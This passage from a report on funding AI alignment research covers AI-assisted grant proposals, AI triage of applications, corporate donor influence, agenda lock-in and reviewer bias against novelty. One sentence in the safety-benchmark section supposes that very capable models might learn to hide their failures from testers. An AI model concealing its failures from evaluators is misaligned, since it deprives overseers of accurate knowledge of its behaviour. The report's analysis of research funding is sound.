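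In the contest model, making proposals easier to write doesn't reduce the total effort, because applicants prepare stronger proposals until they have put in as much effort as before. The more serious danger is that AI could make a poor idea as easy to present well as a good one. The panel would then learn very little from proposals, and the funder would in effect be choosing projects at random without acknowledging it.

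Evidence from the United States is mixed so far. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) examined confidential proposals from two large universities. Proposals with more signs of AI writing were more likely to win NIH grants, even among proposals by the same researcher, but the study found no clear link at the National Science Foundation. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports that AI-assisted proposals also tended to be less original. For a field that needs new agendas, lower originality is a bigger concern than the extra reading.

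Funders have started to use AI to handle the extra applications. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that a British cybersecurity program had used AI to reject half its applications before any person read them. After a backlash, the program agreed to reassess every application (*Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed*, also in Times Higher Education, 2026). Objections to this kind of screening would be at least as strong in alignment, where most models tested on TASTE did little better than chance at matching experts' preferences.

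Applicants could do some of the reading that experts do now. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated a machine learning conference in which each submission supplies a reader, these readers rank short summaries in sets of ten, and only the finalists get full reviews. With an optional AI check for basic errors at the start, the simulated process took a little over half the expert time of the present system and selected papers more accurately. If a funder received 800 applications and had 20 people rank each summary, the ranking would take 1,600 hours at an hour per set, or two hours per applicant.

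But their simulation defines quality as whatever readers agree on, so it can't show what would happen to an unpopular agenda. Alignment applicants would also be ranking competitors, many of whom work on rival agendas. If most applicants worked on current models, a theoretical proposal could rank poorly for reasons unrelated to its merit.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and only pays for more "already-vetted, high-quality projects". This is believable because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals.

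The program's rules let funders influence selection. UK AISI's guidance says each funder may review and score applications by its own criteria, and OpenAI can speak only for its own contribution. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organization in the coalition, up to $1 million of Canadian money was reserved for Canadian research, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in computing credits. These conditions are public and fairly harmless, but they meant the selection board did not have a single pool of money to spend as it liked.

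Personal connections are another concern. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* lists Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the program's advisers. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, later won a grant. The advisory board has no vote in the published selection process, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review onward.

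A company can also influence research without choosing any grants. Grantees who want another grant may avoid work that would embarrass a major donor, and researchers who depend on donated computing or access to models have even more reason to be careful. LawZero's award is mild evidence against a strong bias of this kind, since its plan for an AI that doesn't act as an agent is quite different from what the companies sell. One award can't rule out bias in the other 59, or in what people chose to propose.

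The AI Safety Fund is closer to its corporate donors. The Meridian Institute, an independent organization, managed it at first. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, so the companies now manage, through their own association, a fund that pays for tests of their products. They know which tests would be useful, but they also have an interest in which ones become standard.

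Public funders could make company money easier to trust by accepting it only after they have ranked the proposals, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's contribution. They could then publish how the winning proposals ranked and which donor paid for each, so that anyone could check whether a company's money had gone to the next proposals in the ranking.

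## How funding mechanisms affect adjacent research and agenda lock-in

An open call can invite researchers from any field, but few people will leave a subject they know well just because there is money in another. This limits how much an alignment funder can attract adjacent research, which is work in another field or on a related AI problem that was begun for other reasons but may help alignment. The same reluctance makes existing alignment agendas hard to leave and can contribute to agenda lock-in, where funding, hiring and reviewing keep a field on its present agendas even if others are better.

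### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic. NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but also sets money aside for targeted calls, partly to fill gaps its staff see in its grants. Myers used software to compare each call with what scientists had already published, then looked at who applied. He accounted for generous calls attracting more competitors. Moving a scientist's next project by one standard deviation took a fourfold increase in expected funding. An earlier version of the paper, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost at an extra $1 million a year.

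One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. In Myers's example, for a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that a funding call's similarity to a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply much more than the money on offer.

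Persuading alignment researchers to change topics may cost less than persuading biomedical scientists. Myers attributes the cost of switching partly to equipment, since a single piece for a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, and partly to specialized knowledge and personal preference. Someone who moves from interpretability to control can keep using the same AI models, and a mathematician has little equipment to replace. Both would still have to learn a new literature and give up some of the advantage they had in their old field.

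Myers found that targeted calls attracted scientists who were more productive, which may more than justify the extra cost.

It is less clear that winning a targeted grant changes what a scientist works on. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) studied 21 calls that a Swedish foundation issued between 2011 and 2018. It measured how closely scientists' papers matched the text of each call, and compared winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved toward the call's topic more than non-applicants did, but winners moved no more than rejected applicants did. The paper also reports that NIH winners in Myers's data published work close to the call at first and drifted away after a few years.

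Mancuso and Broström had expected applicants to change research direction even without a grant, because writing a proposal can give people new ideas and collaborators. Some may also have applied because they were already changing direction, which matching on past work can't rule out. If writing a proposal changes what people work on, the researchers the Alignment Project turned down could matter to the field almost as much as those it funded. UK AISI could check this by comparing what both groups publish over the next few years.

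### How reviewers treat newcomers and new directions

People who decide to move still have to get past reviewers. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, some from the field of the disease in question and some from outside it. Reviewers and applicants didn't know each other's identities.

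Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a 10-point scale, than those whose expertise was farthest away. They think specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. They looked for signs that reviewers were protecting their own interests and found none. Wang's paper on golden tickets cites the scoring result the wrong way round.

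This is mildly encouraging for adjacent research, since alignment researchers might review a complexity theorist's proposal more favorably than other complexity theorists would. But all 150 proposals were about the same kind of disease, so reviewers didn't have to judge whether a proposal was relevant. Alignment reviewers do, and an outsider's proposal is most likely to fail on relevance.

The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.7 points lower than the least novel ones. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth. This evidence is weaker, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the analysis used only 689 of the 2,130 reviews. The most novel proposals may also have been less promising.

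Reviewers' attention to risk could explain part of the penalty. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked reviewers to score proposals from mock comments that described different risks and weaknesses. The risks predicted the scores better than the strengths did.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined what happens when scientists later seek to renew their grants. They followed 103,164 funding periods of standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2015 and used the resulting papers to measure risk in four ways. The table compares the riskiest tenth with the least risky tenth, after adjusting for the scientist, the institution and the grant.

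| Sign of risk | Fall in renewal rate | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|
| Results were unusually good or unusually bad | 9.5 points | 20.5% |
| Papers displaced earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points | 24.4% |
| The scientist moved away from his or her own past work | 6.9 points | 15.2% |
| The work differed from what others in the field were doing | 4.0 points | 9.5% |

The figures imply that the renewal rate for scientists who changed direction fell from about 45% to 38%. Novelty was associated with a higher renewal rate, unlike in the medical school experiment. That experiment looked at proposals, while the renewal study looked at the results of grants that reviewers had already approved. Reviewers may also accept a new idea more readily from someone continuing the same line of research.

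Azoulay and Greenblatt couldn't see unsuccessful applications, so some of these scientists may not have been refused. Someone who had moved to a new subject might have let the old grant end and applied for a different one. Some penalty for risk may be reasonable, but among renewed grants, patents cited the riskier ones more often, which suggests that reviewers had held them to too high a standard. Azoulay and Greenblatt also found a larger penalty for new investigators.

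If alignment reviewers behave similarly, they will discourage researchers from abandoning an approach that isn't working. An interpretability researcher who loses faith in a method can keep improving it and apply for renewal with a consistent record, or admit that it failed and apply as a beginner in something else. Admitting the failure would benefit the field, but it would reduce the researcher's chance of getting funded.

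### How lock-in could happen

Agenda lock-in could develop through a feedback loop. A funder supports an agenda, and the grantees hire younger researchers and train them in its methods. Some of those researchers later review proposals, hire for other organizations or advise donors. They recommend the kind of work they know how to judge, so the same agenda gets more money and trains more people.

Parts of this loop are easy to find. Myers (2023) notes in *Experimentation at NIH* that NIH often picks its reviewers from its current grantees. In alignment, evaluators often work for organizations that need grants. For example, MIRI staff were evaluators on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main track.

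How quickly the loop narrows a field depends on the decision rule. For example, 60% of reviewers might belong to agenda A and 40% to agenda B, with both sides submitting the same number of proposals and reviewers approving only their own side's work. If one randomly chosen reviewer decides on each proposal, agenda A gets 60% of the grants. If the grantees become the next reviewers, the split stays at 60 to 40.

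If two reviewers must both approve a proposal, A's proposals pass 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and B's pass 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so A gets 36/52, or 69%, of the grants. A's share rises to 84% in the next round and 96% in the one after, although no one has learned anything about which agenda is better.

Real reviewers are much less loyal than this. In an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, reviewers were hardest on the work closest to their own. However, they worked alone and didn't know the applicants' names. Members of NIH committees know who is applying and discuss the proposals together, and a study cited by Boudreau and colleagues found that they favored researchers close to them. Alignment grantmaking is usually more like the committees than the experiment.

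An agenda can also keep its lead even when every reviewer is impartial. For example, far more people work on iterative alignment than on control, so the larger group will normally submit more good proposals. A funder who picks the best ones will preserve much of the difference in size.

The loop isn't always bad. If an agenda attracts money because its methods work, the people it trains should have more influence. Lock-in occurs only when the loop continues after the reasons for it no longer hold. In medicine, a failed clinical trial can interrupt the loop. Alignment funders get less feedback, so a mistaken agenda could continue for much longer.

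### When a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) provides the best evidence that established researchers can hold back a field. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, and compares 3,076 small subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading figures were still alive.

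After a star scientist died, the star's former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published about 9% more. Within five years, their additional papers had made up for the decline. These other researchers published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but no more in the bottom quarter. NIH grants shifted in the same way.

Most of the newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its usual questions but drew on outside research, so they brought in adjacent research in roughly the sense that matters for alignment. Their papers generally added to earlier work and didn't overturn it.

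The stars seldom controlled funding. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on NIH review panels, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away mainly because they didn't want to challenge someone so prominent. Fewer outsiders arrived where the star's surviving collaborators could limit access to grants or journals, but this finding is only a correlation.

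A dominant funder might discourage people in a similar way. If researchers believe that Coefficient Giving dislikes a topic, they may never propose it, and the foundation's staff won't know what they missed. But the foundation differs from a star in two ways. NIH's money was still there for newcomers after a star died, whereas if Coefficient Giving closed, more than half of the field's philanthropic funding would disappear, as the FTX Future Fund's money did in 2022. The foundation can also pay people to challenge the agendas it already supports, which a leading scientist would rarely do.

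The study is therefore more relevant to well-known researchers who advise several funders at once than to the funders themselves. It gives no reason to expect that alignment research would improve if its largest funder left. A funder could apply the result while a famous researcher is still alive by sometimes inviting proposals on that researcher's topic from people who have never worked with them.

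### Does adjacent research help alignment?

Supporters of adjacent research think alignment needs methods and people that the field doesn't yet have. UK AISI designed the Alignment Project around this idea. Its *Our priority research areas* divides the agenda into questions for particular disciplines, from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and suggests that specialists go straight to their own area. It also invites proposals on problems it doesn't list, as long as they would help prevent AI systems from taking dangerous actions or from attempting them. Organizing the questions by discipline lowers one of the barriers Myers identified, because newcomers can start with a question in terms they already understand.

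Coefficient Giving's $10 million grant to draw mathematicians into AI safety relies more on one person, Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. Although a famous scientist can discourage outsiders from entering a field, one who moves into a new field might bring others along. It is too early to tell whether this will happen with the grant. The Swedish and NIH results suggest counting how many of the mathematicians still work on safety several years later, not just how many accept the first invitation.

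Skeptics object that researchers may relabel ordinary work as safety research. Myers (2023) found that the scientists most likely to answer a targeted call were those whose work already matched it, and some of them might have done the same research anyway. Myers lists as an open question whether NIH's targeted calls fund anything that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study that gave this concern a statistical basis. The study found that scores on safety benchmarks often rise as models become more capable in general. A developer can then present a general improvement in capability as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

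A funder can guard against this by asking how much a method improves safety at a given level of capability. Imagine that, across existing models, a safety score typically follows the line

safety = 28 + 0.7 × capability

A model with a capability score of 60 should then have a safety score of 70. If a new method raises its safety score to 78 without changing its capability, the method has added 8 points. If the method also raises capability to 70, the line predicts a safety score of 77, leaving 1 point that the capability gain doesn't explain.

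Such a benchmark can still be useful despite the correlation, because users are better off if more capable models tell fewer falsehoods. But developers will probably make their models more capable without a grant, so a philanthropic funder gains little by paying for the improvement that comes from capability. The correlation could also disappear if very capable models learned to hide their failures from testers.

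Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm. Researchers would give some people ordinary tools such as web search, give others the model as well, and also test the model by itself. If H is the performance of people without the model and HAI is their performance with it, the measure is

U = HAI / H

If people complete a harmful task 10% of the time without the model and 30% with it, U is 3. A more capable model without better safeguards would tend to score worse on this test, so a developer couldn't easily pass off greater capability as safety. However, the test measures how much a model helps people misuse it, not whether the model itself would pursue the wrong goals, so it only partly answers the objection for alignment research.

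Progress on safety benchmarks doesn't have to come from general capability, though. Chen and colleagues' AI agents made progress by changing how existing models were trained.

The other objection is that adjacent research may speed up AI development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and could bring forward the systems that alignment researchers worry about. Supporters can answer that companies would have developed the method anyway, but then the grant didn't add much safety either. A funder defending such a project has to explain why the safety benefit depends on the grant and the commercial benefit doesn't. That is easier for a mathematical result about how to supervise AI systems than for a general improvement in training.

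### How the five mechanisms compare

In the table below, an answer is "measured" if researchers have data on it, even from another field. It is "inferred" if it follows from the mechanism's rules or a few known cases, and "conjectured" if there is an argument for it but little direct evidence.

| Mechanism | Who can get adjacent work funded? | What would make it drop a failing agenda? |
|---|---|---|
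| Donor-driven funding | Anyone who convinces one donor, evaluator or regrantor (inferred) | The last supporter with a budget gives up or runs out of money (conjectured) |
| Foundation grant | People whose field an investigator understands (inferred) | New staff, new advice or a smaller budget (inferred) |
| Program manager | People whose methods fit the manager's plan, even if reviewers object (inferred) | The manager changes course, or the program ends (inferred) |
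| Open call | Mostly people whose past work is already close to the topic (measured at NIH, for who applies) | Reviewers lose confidence in it, or the funder changes the topics (conjectured) |
| Partial lottery | Anyone who passes the screening and is lucky (inferred) | Reviewers stop letting its proposals into the draw (conjectured) |

Donor-driven funding is probably the easiest kind for an outsider to get, if they have a personal connection. But a single donor can both start an agenda and keep it going after everyone else has given up on it. This does little harm when the donor has $50,000 a year to give, but more when the donor is one of the field's few very large ones.

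A foundation can act quickly once someone on its staff sees the relevance of an outside field, as the grant to Tsimerman shows. The record on dropping agendas is less reassuring. Open Philanthropy reconsidered its grants in 2022 because money had become scarce, not because research results had been disappointing. In that decision, as in its growing grants to MIRI, the size of the budget may have mattered more than new evidence about the research.

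Program managers have the clearest power to stop work. At ARPA-E, they also funded many proposals that reviewers had scored poorly, though Goldstein and Kearney's data don't show how many came from outside energy research. ARIA canceled an £18 million award within Safeguarded AI when the program manager's forecast changed, but the program kept his broader approach. A manager can't be expected to notice that the whole approach is wrong, so the fixed end date is an important protection because funding then stops unless someone decides to continue it.

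Open calls have the fewest formal barriers to outsiders, but the people nearest to the topic are the most likely to apply, and reviewers tend to mark down the most novel proposals. The funder can change the topics each round, but if past grantees choose the topics and review the proposals, they may see little need to change them. The NIH renewal data suggest that reviewers would also make it harder for individual researchers to leave a failing agenda.

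A lottery leaves the strength of the loop unchanged. If one agenda supplies 80% of the proposals that pass the screening, it will win about 80% of the grants on average, just as the split between agendas A and B stayed the same when one random reviewer made each decision. A lottery can keep a small agenda from disappearing, but the selection doesn't depend on whether that agenda deserves to grow or end.

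A funder using any of these mechanisms could make it easier for researchers to change their minds. It could ask grantees at the start what result would persuade them to stop, and promise a year's salary to anyone who gets that result, publishes it and moves to a different agenda. Coefficient Giving already often pays for a final year when it declines to renew a grant, so the extra cost might be small. Some people would give up too early, or overstate a failure to collect the money. To limit this, the funder could have someone outside the project check that the result had occurred.
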